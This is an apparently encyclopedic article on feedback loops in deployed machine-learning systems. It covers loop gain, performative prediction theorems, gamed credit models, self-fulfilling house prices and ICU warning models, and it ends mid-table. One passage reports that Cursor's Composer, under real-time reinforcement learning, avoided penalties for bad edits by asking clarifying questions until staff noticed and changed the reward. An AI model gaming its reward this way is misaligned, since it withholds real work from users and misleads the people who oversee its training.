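# Feedback loops in deployed AI systems that adapt to their own recent performance

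## What a performance feedback loop is and what it can do

In a performance feedback loop, an automated system acts, its actions change the world slightly, someone measures the results, and the system adjusts to the measurement before it acts again. Recommender systems, advertising bidders, credit models, trading programs and AI assistants can all run in such loops. These loops are awkward to reason about because the system partly causes the results used to adjust it. For example, a video recommendation service checks its forecasts against viewing that its recommendations helped to bring about, whereas a weather service checks its forecasts against rain that would have fallen anyway.

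The study of feedback loops is older than machine learning. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, Norbert Wiener introduced cybernetics in 1948 as the study of control and communication in systems whose actions affect what they later observe. Machine-learning researchers now call it performativity when a prediction changes the thing it predicts.

### The parts of the loop

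*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) describes a video service, used here as the running example. The deployed system is a model that predicts how long a visitor will watch a given clip. Its action is to place clips with a high predicted watch time where more people will see them. The world's response is whatever visitors then do. A performance signal is any measure of recent results that a system uses to change itself, and in this case it is the recorded watch time. The update rule is the procedure that uses this signal to change the system, here by refitting the model to the new records. The service then deploys the refitted model, and the loop repeats.

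Watch time is a realistic choice of signal. *FlowTime* (2026), a paper on predicting it, describes short-video platforms as moving from click-through rate (the share of displayed items that people click) towards measures of deeper engagement such as watch time.

*Interventions in Closed-Loop Learning* (2026) describes any closed-loop AI system as three operations. The first produces an output from the current state, the second turns that output and some outside information into feedback, and the third turns the feedback into the next state. The state may be a draft, an answer, a policy or a belief. The feedback may be a prediction error, a reward, a critique, a user's preference or the judgement of an automatic checker.

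### A loop with one number

Follow a single clip, and write x(t) for the watch time that the model predicts after t updates. Hardt assumes that the average watch time the service then records has two parts. One part, s, does not depend on the model at all; think of it as the pull of the clip itself. The other part is proportional to the prediction, because the prediction decides the placement. If the service refits the model by minimising the squared error, the best new prediction is simply the average of what it recorded, so

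x(t+1) = s + g·x(t).

The loop gain g is the factor by which one full pass around the loop multiplies a small deviation. With a gain of 0.5, raising the prediction by ten seconds raises the recorded watch time by five seconds. The gain is negative when a higher prediction lowers the result. Hardt gives the example of traffic forecasts, where drivers crowd onto the recommended road and jam it. For the clip, the gain could be negative if heavy promotion brought in people with little interest in it, who left early.

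Suppose that s is 33 seconds and that the first model predicts 20. Applying the formula five times for each of four gains gives these predictions, in seconds:

| Loop gain g | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | s/(1 − g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 43 | 54.5 | 60.3 | 63.1 | 64.6 | 66 |
| −0.5 | 20 | 23 | 21.5 | 22.3 | 21.9 | 22.1 | 22 |
| 1.2 | 20 | 57 | 101.4 | 154.7 | 218.6 | 295.3 | −165 |
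| −1.2 | 20 | 9 | 22.2 | 6.4 | 25.4 | 2.6 | 15 |

At 0.5, the prediction rises smoothly towards 66 seconds, and each update halves the remaining gap. At −0.5, each update also halves the gap, but the prediction alternates above and below 22 seconds, which is a damped oscillation. At 1.2, the prediction grows without limit. At −1.2, it alternates above and below 15 seconds, and each swing is wider than the last.

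The last column holds the fixed point, the state that the update leaves unchanged. Call it x\*. It must satisfy x\* = s + g·x\*, which gives x\* = s/(1 − g) whenever g is not 1. Subtracting that equation from the update rule leaves

x(t+1) − x\* = g·(x(t) − x\*),

so after t updates the distance from the fixed point is g^t times the distance at the start. It shrinks to nothing if |g| is below 1, and for any start away from the fixed point it does so only then. A fixed point from which small deviations die out in this way is stable. The sign of g decides whether the prediction approaches from one side or hops across, and the size of g decides whether it approaches at all. For a gain of 1.2 a fixed point exists on paper, at minus 165 seconds, and the predictions flee from it.

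At g = 1 the prediction grows by 33 seconds with every update and has no fixed point. At g = −1 it alternates between 20 and 13 seconds indefinitely. At g = 0.9 the prediction still converges, but its fixed point is 330 seconds, ten times what the clip contributes by itself, and it needs between six and seven updates to halve its distance from that point.

An operator rarely knows g in advance. Hardt shows that two successive updates are enough to recover it in this model, because each change in the prediction is g times the previous change. In the top row of the table, the first change is 23 seconds and the second is 11.5, so g is 0.5. This method fails if the audience or its response to placement shifts between the updates, because the ratio of the two changes then mixes the loop's effect with that shift. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), which also treats the strength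 of feedback as generally unknown in applications, gives a statistical estimator for it. Feedback was fairly mild in the paper's two practical settings; the strong case was a synthetic experiment in which the feedback was increased. Two settings are too few to generalize about the size of loop gains in deployed products.

A real service predicts watch time for many clips at once, and promoting one takes viewers from another. The single number g is therefore replaced by a matrix of how each prediction affects each result. By the same test, retraining converges from every starting point if and only if all the matrix's eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in absolute value. The eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix scales or flips particular combinations of deviations.

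### Loops that bend

The linear relationship holds only over a limited range because, leaving replays aside, nobody watches a 90-second clip for 295 seconds or for less than zero. Limiting the formula to values between 0 and 90 seconds changes both of the unstable rows. With a gain of 1.2, the prediction goes 20, 57, 90 and stays at 90, the length of the clip. With a gain of −1.2, the swings widen until the prediction hits zero, and it then alternates between 0 and 33 seconds.

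That last pattern is a limit cycle, a repeating sequence of states that a system settles into instead of a fixed point. A physics paper, *Feedback percolation on complex networks* (2026), finds a limit cycle in a model network, where delayed negative feedback makes the size of the largest connected cluster go back and forth between two values.

Non-linear loops can also produce lock-in and chaos. In lock-in, the system settles in a poor state because it no longer gathers the evidence that would correct it. For example, if the system never shows a clip because its predicted watch time is very low, it never collects the viewing data that could raise the prediction. In chaos, the system's behaviour stays within bounds but never repeats, and tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially.

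When the line is replaced by a smooth curve, the test on |g| still works for small deviations from a fixed point. The curve is nearly straight close to that point, so its slope there can be used in place of g. Large deviations can end up somewhere else.

### Why the sign of the feedback does not settle the matter

The sign of the feedback alone does not determine whether a loop is stable, although people often take "positive feedback" to mean instability and "negative feedback" to mean stability. A positive gain means that a higher prediction produces a higher result, and a negative gain means the reverse. In the table, the loops with gains of 0.5 and −0.5 settle, while those with gains of 1.2 and −1.2 diverge. A thermostat is the standard example of negative feedback, since it heats more when the room is colder than the set point, but a heater that responds too strongly or too late will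 overshoot in both directions. *Physical AI* also uses the thermostat as its example and warns that negative feedback is not synonymous with stability.

The terms "positive" and "negative" feedback have a second problem, which *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) points out. In systems theory they mean amplifying and dampening, but elsewhere they often mean good and bad. One survey, for example, uses "negative" for a loop in which imprisonment cuts people off from finance and thereby raises reoffending, which an engineer would call positive feedback. Pagan and colleagues prefer to ask whether a loop converges, and to what. Their remark that positive feedback guarantees instability in linear systems is too strong, because the loop with a gain of 0.5 is linear and self-reinforcing, yet settles at 66 seconds. The remark does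 fit a quantity that would stay constant without feedback and to which the feedback adds, such as a debt that accrues interest, because the total gain is then above 1 from the start.

A loop can also converge on a bad result. Suppose clip A's own appeal is worth 30 seconds and its loop gain is 0.5, so it settles at 60 seconds. Clip B's own appeal is worth only 20 seconds, but it responds more to promotion, with a gain of 0.75, so it settles at 80. Both loops are stable and the predictions match the records, yet the service ranks the worse clip first. The data it collects at that point would give it no reason to change the order. Hardt allows for this mismatch between settled predictions and the underlying signal when the strength of feedback differs between items.

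Performative risk is a model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) discusses an example in which methods that look for stable models converge to the one with the highest performative risk, and constructs another in which the stable model can be worse than the best one by an arbitrarily large margin. *Performative Prediction* (2020), a founding paper of the theory of retraining, shows that every stable model is close to the best one if the loss function is curved enough and does not react too sharply to changes in the data. Operators who know only that their model has stopped changing therefore cannot tell whether it is close to the best one.

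### What changes, and how often

An update can change all the weights of a neural network (the numerical parameters that training sets) or just one number. An autobidder, software that adjusts an advertiser's bids to meet a spending or return target, may only raise or lower a bid, and a fraud filter may only shift the score above which it blocks a payment. Agents built on language models can also change their behavior without any change to their weights. For example, an agent may store a note after a failed task and load it before the next one, or another program may rewrite the agent's prompt based on its scores.

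Bids, prompts and stored notes can change within minutes, but model weights used to change slowly. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain wrote in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that most language model providers released a new model to users only every few months. Their own system, which suggests a programmer's next edit in the code editor Cursor, handled over 400 million requests a day, and they could deploy a new version and collect its data in one and a half to two hours. They trained it on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. In a simplified version, the reward was 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. A suggestion with acceptance probability p therefore had an expected reward of p − 0.25, which is positive only when p is above 25%. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher.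 Making fewer suggestions also changed the data available for later training, because the system cannot observe whether a programmer would have accepted a suggestion it did not show.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its model for larger coding tasks, with a new version as often as every five hours. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that at one point this training favoured clarifying questions over risky edits. Part of the reward depended on the model's edits, so the model could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking a question instead. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until staff, who were monitoring it separately from the reward, noticed the drop and changed the reward.

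The gain applies to each pass, so a deviation grows faster in a system that updates more often. Twelve passes at a gain of 1.2 multiply a deviation by about nine. That takes a day if the system updates every two hours and a year if it updates monthly, which gives people far more time to notice that the deviation is growing.

### Where the decision re-enters the system

Loops also differ in where the system's decisions feed back. Pagan and colleagues describe an automated decision as a pipeline. A person from some population enters the pipeline, and the system has access to that person's real attributes only through recorded features. A model trained on past cases then makes a prediction, followed by a decision and later an outcome. The decision can feed back into any of five places in the pipeline, and they found examples of all five among the 27 papers they reviewed.

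| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who turns up next time | Non-native speakers abandon a voice assistant that understands them badly |
| Individual | The person's real attributes | News recommendations shift a reader's opinions |
| Feature | The recorded attributes | A repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score |
| ML model | Which cases enter the training data | A hiring model sees the later performance only of people who got the job |
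| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | A high predicted risk brings a higher interest rate, which makes default likelier |

Several of these loops can run at once in the same product. The video service has an outcome loop because promotion lengthens viewing. It also has an ML model loop if it never shows clips with low predictions, and an individual loop if visitors' tastes drift towards what they see.

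Some feedback loops are what Pagan and colleagues call adversarial, meaning that people respond strategically to the decision rule. The data may look the same whether a response changes the real attribute or only the recorded features. A student who studies harder because a college has published its admission criteria changes the real attribute, while a loan applicant who opens extra credit lines to raise a score changes only the recorded features, not the ability to repay.

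Pagan and colleagues simulated these loops in a recommender with 1,000 users in two groups and a single item, which the system showed to anyone whose predicted chance of clicking exceeded one half. In most of the runs, average interest in the item was 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2. For the sampling loop, they assumed that users who did not get the recommendation left, and that newcomers joined each group in proportion to its current size. Group 2 fell from 504 users to 89 after 10,000 steps and stayed there. In the individual loop, users' interests polarised. In the outcome loop, the model began unbiased but settled into overstating group 1's interest by about 0.2 and understating group 2's by the same amount. In the ML model loop, prediction errors for group 1 disappeared quickly. Those for group 2 lasted longer, and disappeared only because noise in the records occasionally led the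 system to recommend the item to someone in that group.

The feature loop helped by correcting a bias in the records. Both groups had the same true interest, but the records initially understated group 2's interest by 0.2. This error shrank as clicks came in and was gone after 50,000 steps. All these end states depend on the simulation's assumptions, especially the rule about newcomers, and none of the figures measures a real platform. The simulation does show that loops can all stabilize but end in very different states.

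### One system or several

Everything so far concerns a system that reacts to its own results. The video service decides how strongly placement follows the prediction and how it refits the model, so it controls most of what determines g. Many deployed systems also react to one another or to a shared signal, and the same strength of reaction is then more likely to cause problems.

Suppose two rival video services each have a gain of 0.5 on their own predictions, and each also responds to deviations in the other's predictions at a rate of 0.6. If both services' predictions are one second too high, the next update makes each of them 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1 seconds too high, and the deviation keeps growing with later updates. An engineer who tested either service while the other's predictions were held fixed would measure a gain of 0.5 and find nothing wrong.

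A shared signal can have the same effect even if no firm monitors its rivals. Suppose a trading program responds to a deviation in a market price so that 0.12 of the deviation reappears in the next price. One such program is harmless because the deviation nearly disappears within two rounds. Ten of them responding to the same price at the same time form a loop with a gain of 1.2, even though no single firm built that loop.

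## Retraining a model on data it has influenced

The theory of performance feedback loops is most developed for a single system that one operator retrains. Economists studied the problem first. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that economic forecasting could not work, because a forecast published with enough authority would change the economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that such a forecast can still come true. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, the outcome can be plotted against the forecast that causes it as a curve across a square. If the curve has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal on which the outcome equals the forecast.

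This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists but doesn't show how to reach it. The clip with a loop gain of −1.2 had a fixed point at 15 seconds, but every retraining moved the prediction further from it.

### Stable models and optimal models

In 2020 Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt brought the question into machine learning with *Performative Prediction*. Its main tool is the distribution map, which maps a model's parameters, θ, to D(θ), the distribution of cases (features and outcomes together) that the operator will observe after deploying that model. For a bank, D(θ) covers both what applicants put on their forms and who later defaults. D(θ) depends only on the current model, not on the models the bank used before. This effectively assumes that people finish responding before the next retraining, so populations that respond slowly need a different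 analysis.

Write ℓ(z; θ) for the loss of model θ on a case z. In these symbols the performative risk, introduced earlier, is

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over cases z from D(θ).

The parameters appear in both the loss and the data. A performatively optimal model minimises this whole expression. Retraining instead treats the data from the last deployed model, θ, as fixed and finds the best fit to them, G(θ), so its update rule is θ(t+1) = G(θ(t)). A performatively stable model θ\* is a fixed point of that rule, θ\* = G(θ\*).

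Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the model forecasts heads with probability ½ + θX. The coin really lands heads with probability ½ + μX + gθX, where μ is its own lean and g is the pull of the forecast. Under squared error, retraining gives θ(t+1) = μ + g·θ(t). This is the same loop as for the clip, and its fixed point is μ/(1 − g). Minimising the performative risk gives μ/(1 − 2g) instead. With μ and g both set to 0.2, the results are:

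| Model | θ | Forecast of heads when X = 1 | Actual chance of heads | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before the forecast had any pull | 0.200 | 70.0% | 74.0% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.250 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.333 | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The optimal model's forecast is off by almost seven percentage points, yet its average squared error is the lowest of the three. The exaggerated forecast moves the coin further from even odds, which makes it easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. Switching from the stable model to the optimal one raises the error on the current data by 0.007, but the resulting shift in the data then lowers it by 0.011. Retraining accounts only for the first change, so it would never make the switch.

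Steering sometimes has no benefit. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) describes a travel-time forecast with a negative gain, like the traffic forecasts mentioned earlier. The stable model in this example is also optimal because it predicts every trip exactly.

### The convergence theorem

Whether retraining is sure to reach a stable model depends on three quantities.

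- The sensitivity ε measures how strongly the data respond to the model. If the parameters of two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce are at most ε·d apart. The distance between two sets of data is the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance by which one would have to shift the cases in one set to turn it into the other.
- The smoothness β concerns the gradient of the loss, which is the pull that a case exerts on the parameters during training. If a case moves by some distance, its pull changes by at most β times that distance.
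- The curvature γ is the minimum rate at which the loss steepens away from its lowest point. With a high γ the loss is a narrow bowl, and tilting it slightly hardly moves the bottom. A loss with γ above zero is strongly convex.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that if

εβ/γ < 1,

then exactly one stable model exists and retraining converges to it from any starting point. After k rounds, the remaining distance is at most (εβ/γ)^k times the distance at the start.

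The proof compares two deployed models, θ and φ, whose parameters are a distance d apart. Their data differ by at most εd, so at any given setting of the parameters the average pull of the two data sets differs by at most βεd. Now look at G(φ), the best fit to φ's data. The pull of φ's data is zero there, leaving aside any limits on the parameters, so the pull of θ's data at the same point is at most βεd. But θ's data have their own best fit, G(θ), and curvature makes their pull at G(φ) at least γ times the distance between the two fits. Therefore

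γ · ‖G(θ) − G(φ)‖ ≤ βε · ‖θ − φ‖,

and dividing by γ shows that one retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. When that number is below 1, the procedure is a contraction, and a standard result, Banach's fixed-point theorem, supplies the single point on which all starting models close in.

So εβ/γ is an upper bound on the size of the loop gain. For the clip with squared error, β/γ is 1 and ε is |g|, so the condition is |g| < 1. In other problems the real gain may be well below the bound, because ε and β describe the worst case over all models and all data. Like the test on |g|, the bound does not depend on the gain's sign. A ratio of 0.5 guarantees that a deviation shrinks to about a thousandth of its original size within ten retrainings, while a ratio of 0.95 guarantees this only after 135.

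Curvature also keeps every stable model within a distance 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where ε is the sensitivity and L is the maximum rate at which the loss itself can change as a case changes. This is the precise form of the closeness result mentioned earlier.

### What can go wrong outside the condition

Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which retraining never settles. The model is a single forecast between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the forecast is ½ or more and 1 if it is lower. Deploying a forecast of 0 makes the outcome 1. Retraining under squared error then moves the forecast to 1, which makes the outcome 0, and the next retraining moves the forecast back to 0. This cycle repeats forever, and every forecast in it has a squared error of 1, the largest possible. No forecast is stable, because none matches the outcome it produces. The optimal forecast is ½, which has a squared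 error of 0.25 every time.

Jumps of this kind occur wherever someone acts on a cutoff. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin, where students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a cutoff get extra help, and actual graduation rates jump at that cutoff. Farina and Perdomo argue that the smoothness assumption on D(θ) therefore excludes important uses in education and medicine. A cutoff should do more damage when more people are near it. If students' scores are well spread out, a small change to the model moves only a few of them across the cutoff and the data change gradually, but if many students share the same score, they all cross at once.

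A second example has no jump, and its sensitivity can be arbitrarily small. The loss is βyθ, with θ between −1 and 1, and the outcome y equals εθ. This loss is convex but has no curvature. If the deployed θ is even slightly positive, y is positive too, and the loss on those data is lowest at θ = −1. Deploying −1 makes y negative, and the loss is then lowest at θ = 1. Retraining alternates between −1 and 1 indefinitely, although a stable model exists at 0. This happens because the loss is linear in θ, so even a slight slope puts its minimum at an endpoint. Training on fixed data has no such trouble with a loss that is convex but lacks curvature, since any minimiser will do. Here the choice of minimiser affects the next data, and only curvature limits how far the minimiser can move.

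Replacing full retraining with smaller updates does not widen the range of ε for which convergence is guaranteed. Repeated gradient descent takes a single step of size η against the average gradient before each redeployment. For very small steps, Perdomo and colleagues could prove convergence only when ε was below γ/(β + γ), and they left open whether this stricter condition was necessary. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues showed that it was not. With a suitable constant step size, gradient descent converges whenever ε is below γ/β, the same threshold as for full retraining. At or above γ/β, they give cases in which it fails for every choice of positive step sizes.

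Suppose a model predicts x, the outcome is y, and the gain g is the change in y caused by a one-unit change in x. With the loss ½(y − x)² and step size η, one gradient step that treats y as fixed multiplies the prediction's deviation from the fixed point by 1 − η(1 − g). At a gain of 1.2 this factor is 1 + 0.2η, so the deviation grows however small the step. At a gain of −1.2 the factor is 1 − 2.2η, so the prediction converges if the steps are small enough. An operator who knows the size of the gain but not its sign can therefore guarantee convergence only when that size is below 1, although some loops above this threshold still settle.

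### Finding a stable model by other means

When retraining fails to reach a stable model, another procedure may still find one. For a single clip with a gain g of 1.2, for example, one can solve x = s + gx directly. But Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* that a fast general procedure is unlikely to exist once the ratio εβ/γ exceeds 1, because finding even one approximately stable model is then PPAD-complete.

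PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution. The proof that a solution exists amounts to following a path through an enormous network from one known end to the other, and the path may be exponentially long. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in the class. The best-known complete problem is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in a game where no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

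The reduction is surprisingly direct. Anagnostides and colleagues choose a loss under which retraining moves the model x straight to the average of the data, so that by choosing how the data respond they can build almost any loop. They then take a function T whose fixed points are hard to find and let the data respond as

(1 − λ)x + λT(x).

This blend has the same fixed points as T. When λ is small, it moves x only slightly, so its sensitivity is barely above 1. However, the search must be more precise, because a point can be nearly fixed under the blend without being nearly fixed under T.

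The problem stays hard even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model. Without limits on the parameters, that case would be a set of simultaneous linear equations, which computers solve routinely. When each parameter is confined to a range, one must also work out which parameters end up at their limits, and the number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of parameters. The problem is also hard when the ratio is only slightly above 1. For a tolerance of 0.0001, the proof already applies to problems with ratios of up to about 1.007. Anagnostides and colleagues give an efficient algorithm for ratios even closer to 1, where the allowed margin above 1 shrinks as the fourth power of the tolerance.

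They also prove, without relying on any conjecture about PPAD, that an algorithm that explores the loop by refitting models needs exponentially many refits in the worst case. These results concern the hardest instances, so they are not evidence that a particular credit model with a ratio of 1.5 would be difficult to stabilise. But these results do rule out a general-purpose repair that keeps to one fixed model. Farina and Perdomo avoid this limit by randomising over several models.

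### Borrowers who game a credit model

Perdomo and colleagues tried out the theorem on a semi-synthetic credit problem. They took 18,357 people from a public credit-scoring dataset, about 45% of whom had defaulted, and trained a logistic regression to predict default from ten features. Applicants could manipulate three of them: the share of available credit they used, their number of open credit lines, and their number of real-estate loans. Before each retraining, every applicant shifted each of these features by −ε times its weight in the deployed model. This is the best response for someone who wants a low risk score but faces a penalty that grows with the square of the change. The manipulation did not affect whether the person defaulted.

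Retraining converged within a few rounds when ε was small. It did not converge when ε was large, and in a version reduced to two features the model visibly oscillated. The theorem's bound on ε was conservative. The curvature came from an added penalty of 1000/18,357, or about 0.054, and the smoothness was at least 2, so the guarantee could hold only for ε below roughly 0.027. Of the values tested, only 0.01 qualified. None met the stricter condition for the paper's gradient descent guarantee, but gradient descent still converged at the small values.

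The experiment confirms, on real features, the general pattern that retraining settles when borrowers respond weakly to the model but not when they respond strongly. It cannot show how strongly actual borrowers respond, because the researchers wrote the response rule and chose ε.

### House prices that follow the estimate

A model can also appear to improve without anyone learning anything about the world. *Analysis of Hidden Feedback Loops in Continuous Machine Learning Systems* (Khritankov, 2021) used the Boston housing dataset to simulate a website that estimates house prices. The first model was trained on 30% of the data, and sales then took place one at a time. With probability p, the buyer and seller agreed on a price scattered around the model's estimate. Otherwise, they traded at the original price in the dataset. A parameter s set the scatter relative to the model's squared error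 on held-out data, so a lower s kept prices closer to the estimate. Each new sale replaced the oldest one in the data, and in the plotted runs the model was retrained every 20 sales.

Khritankov kept a quarter of the current data out of training and used it to score the models by R², the share of the variation in prices that a model accounts for. In the representative runs, R² rose towards 1.0, and it rose faster as p approached 1. A linear model started with a lower score than a model built from decision trees but overtook it after several rounds. Measured accuracy therefore improved as users followed the model, even though the model was no better at predicting what the houses would otherwise have sold for. Holding data out of training did not prevent this, because the held-out sales also came from people who had seen the estimates.

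The effect depends on close adherence by most users. With p below 0.5, R² sometimes did not approach 1 and could even fall, because the scatter in users' prices added noise. At p = 0.75, the effect required s below 1.25 for the linear model and below 0.5 for the tree model.

A rough calculation shows how the loop inflates the score. Let v be the model's average squared error and v₀ its error on the original prices, and suppose retraining barely changes the estimates. The next error is then (1 − p)v₀ + ps·v, which is the familiar linear loop with a gain of ps. For p = 0.7 and s = 0.3, the gain is 0.21 and the error settles at 38% of its original value. By this calculation, the score stays below 1 as long as some people still pay the original price. The calculation is too crude to match all of Khritankov's results, because its error grows once s exceeds 1, where his linear model still did well.

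He suggests keeping a simple baseline model running and treating a steady improvement in its score as a warning. *Does Machine Learning Amplify Pricing Errors in the Housing Market?* (2023) reaches a related conclusion by mathematical analysis. In its model, the loop makes the pricing algorithm underestimate its own error, sellers then rely on it too much, and sale prices can stop reflecting what buyers want. Data from Zillow, an American property site, support some of the model's assumptions, but the full loop has been shown only in theory.

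### Warnings that change who dies

In a hospital, the measured score can move in the opposite direction. When a useful model predicts that a patient is likely to die, staff intervene and the patient survives. The record then combines signs of high risk with a good outcome. In *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care* (2023), Vaid, Sawant and colleagues simulated the effects of retraining on such records, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston.

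For the retraining scenario, the researchers split the data into ten equal periods. They ran a model trained on one period during the next, assumed that a set share of its correct warnings prevented the death, and changed those recorded outcomes to survival. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process. They tuned each model to predict 90% of deaths and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it did not flag. After one retraining, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity.

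The 2022 preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* gives a fuller account. In the Boston data, when only 5% of correct warnings prevented a death, one retraining lowered specificity from 0.44 to 0.27 and the area under the ROC curve from 0.82 to 0.74. The area under the curve is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor. Performance dropped over the first one or two retrainings, then roughly levelled off. Averaged over all rounds, specificity was 0.60 with no intervention, 0.48 when 5% of correct warnings prevented a death and 0.41 when 50% did. The retrained models also tended to make the more dangerous error of underestimating risk, since they had learned to treat patients as safe who survived only because someone had acted on a warning.

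Some of the measured decline occurs because a warning that saves a patient counts as a false alarm in these records. A model that was still just as good at identifying who would die untreated would therefore score worse. Neglect may also account for part of the decline, because the simulation let 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe come to harm that way. Comparing the model's predictions with what would have happened without treatment would separate these effects, but a hospital's records do not contain that information.

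A deployed model can also harm models that the hospital trains later. In a second scenario, Vaid and colleagues deployed a model that predicted acute kidney injury and then trained a new one to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 followed a kidney injury. Preventing half of the injuries that the first model correctly predicted removed 185 of those deaths from the data. The new model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been, depending on how often the interventions worked.

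They tried two remedies for retraining: dropping the patients for whom staff had acted on a prediction, and adding a feature that recorded the action. These mostly restored the model's precision-recall score but not its specificity. The published paper concludes that no single updating method seems to work everywhere and that hospitals may need to record when staff use a model. The results are limited because real adherence and effectiveness are rarely known in advance, and the simulations covered only yes-or-no predictions from tabular data.

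### Neural networks

The theorem does not cover neural networks, because their loss is not convex in the weights. Different weights can also produce identical predictions, and people can only react to the predictions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel, 2023) therefore models the data as depending directly on the predictions. The loss then has to be strongly convex only in the prediction, as squared error is.

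Their condition is √(Cε)·M/γ < 1, where γ is the curvature of the loss in the prediction, M is the largest gradient the loss can have, and C limits how much rarer a kind of case can become after deployment. The sensitivity ε now bounds the shift in the data as measured by the chi-squared divergence, which compares how frequent each kind of case is before and after the shift. A realistic network can only approximate the ideal prediction function, so the left-hand side must be below ½. Retraining then converges to a neighbourhood of the stable predictions, which shrinks as the network's approximation improves.

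The new measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence, is infinite if one model produces a kind of case that never occurs under the other. A response may therefore make existing kinds of cases more or less common, but may not create new ones. The credit simulation above would violate this restriction, because its applicants change their features to values that depend on the model's exact weights. Mofakhami and colleagues show that the restriction is needed by constructing a case in which retraining oscillates forever, however small ε is, when the earth mover's distance is used instead and the other assumptions are kept.

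They ran an experiment on the same credit dataset, using a two-layer network with six hidden units. The bank rejected each applicant with a probability equal to the predicted risk plus a constant δ, and rejected applicants returned with the manipulable features of another, randomly chosen person. The theory guarantees convergence when δ is above about 0.67, and retraining did converge at 0.7 and 0.9. This is a rather easy test, because at δ = 0.7 the bank rejects at least 70% of applicants whatever the model predicts, which leaves the model little to influence. The result extends the theory to networks in principle, but it is weak evidence about large networks whose predictions have a large effect.

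### Who could check the condition

An operator chooses the loss and can usually calculate β and γ, or at least bound them. The sensitivity ε is a maximum over all pairs of models, and the operator observes data only from the models it has deployed. Comparing two deployments gives a lower bound on ε, but an upper bound requires further assumptions about how people respond, however many deployments are compared.

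Some operators can measure their model's effect on the data much more easily than others. A large platform can show different models to randomly chosen groups of users in the same week, which separates the model's effect from other changes over time, as long as the groups do not influence each other. A bank that replaces its scorecard once a year gets only one comparison a year, confounded by changes in interest rates and employment. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) bases the choice of method on how much the operator knows about the distribution map. An operator with a good simulator can retrain as often as it likes without affecting the real world, but if it has to estimate the map from samples, the estimation error carries through to every later step.

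Also, ε may not measure the right thing. Mofakhami and colleagues remark that none of the major applications justifies assuming that the data are sensitive to a model's parameters. They add that people often react to the decisions based on a prediction, which neither version of the theory covers. The theorem is more useful as a guide to what makes retraining safer (weaker influence on the data, more curvature in the loss) than as a test to run before deployment.

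Checking whether a model is stable is far easier than checking whether it is optimal. To check stability, the operator collects data under the current model, retrains, and sees whether the new model does any better on those data. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at such a point never contradict the model. To check optimality, the operator would need to know how every other model would perform on the data that model would produce.

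An optimal model would not necessarily be good for anyone either. Suppose 50% of a group of borrowers default at the normal interest rate and 90% at a punitive one, and a bank charges the punitive rate whenever the predicted risk is above 70%. Predictions of 50% and 90% are both stable, because each leads the bank to charge the rate that makes it come true. The average squared error is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second, because a group in which nearly everyone defaults is easier to predict. A bank that judged its model by prediction error alone would therefore choose the model that predicts 90%, which raises the default rate from 50% to 90%.

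## How step size, delay and noise affect a loop

The calculations so far assumed that the operator gets an exact reading of the results before the next update. In practice, readings often arrive late. A bank learns of a default months after granting the loan, and a card company learns of a fraud when the customer disputes the charge. Readings are also noisy, because each one averages a limited number of cases.

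A delayed measurement can make a sensible correction harmful. Suppose a fraud filter's cutoff is ten points too high, and software lowers it each week by a share η of the measured error. If the measurement is a week old, the software keeps lowering the cutoff for a week after it reaches the right value, because each correction is based on the previous week's cutoff.

### The delay limit

Write x(t) for the deviation from the right value and d for the delay in rounds:

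x(t+1) = x(t) − η·x(t−d).

The deviation dies out if and only if η is above zero and below 2·sin(π/(2(2d+1))), with the angle in radians.

| Delay d | Step size must stay below | Length of one full swing at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 rounds |
| 1 | 1 | 6 rounds |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 rounds |
| 5 | 0.28 | 22 rounds |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 rounds |

Here are three runs with a delay of one round, each of which starts from a deviation of 10 that has already lasted a round:

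| Step size | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
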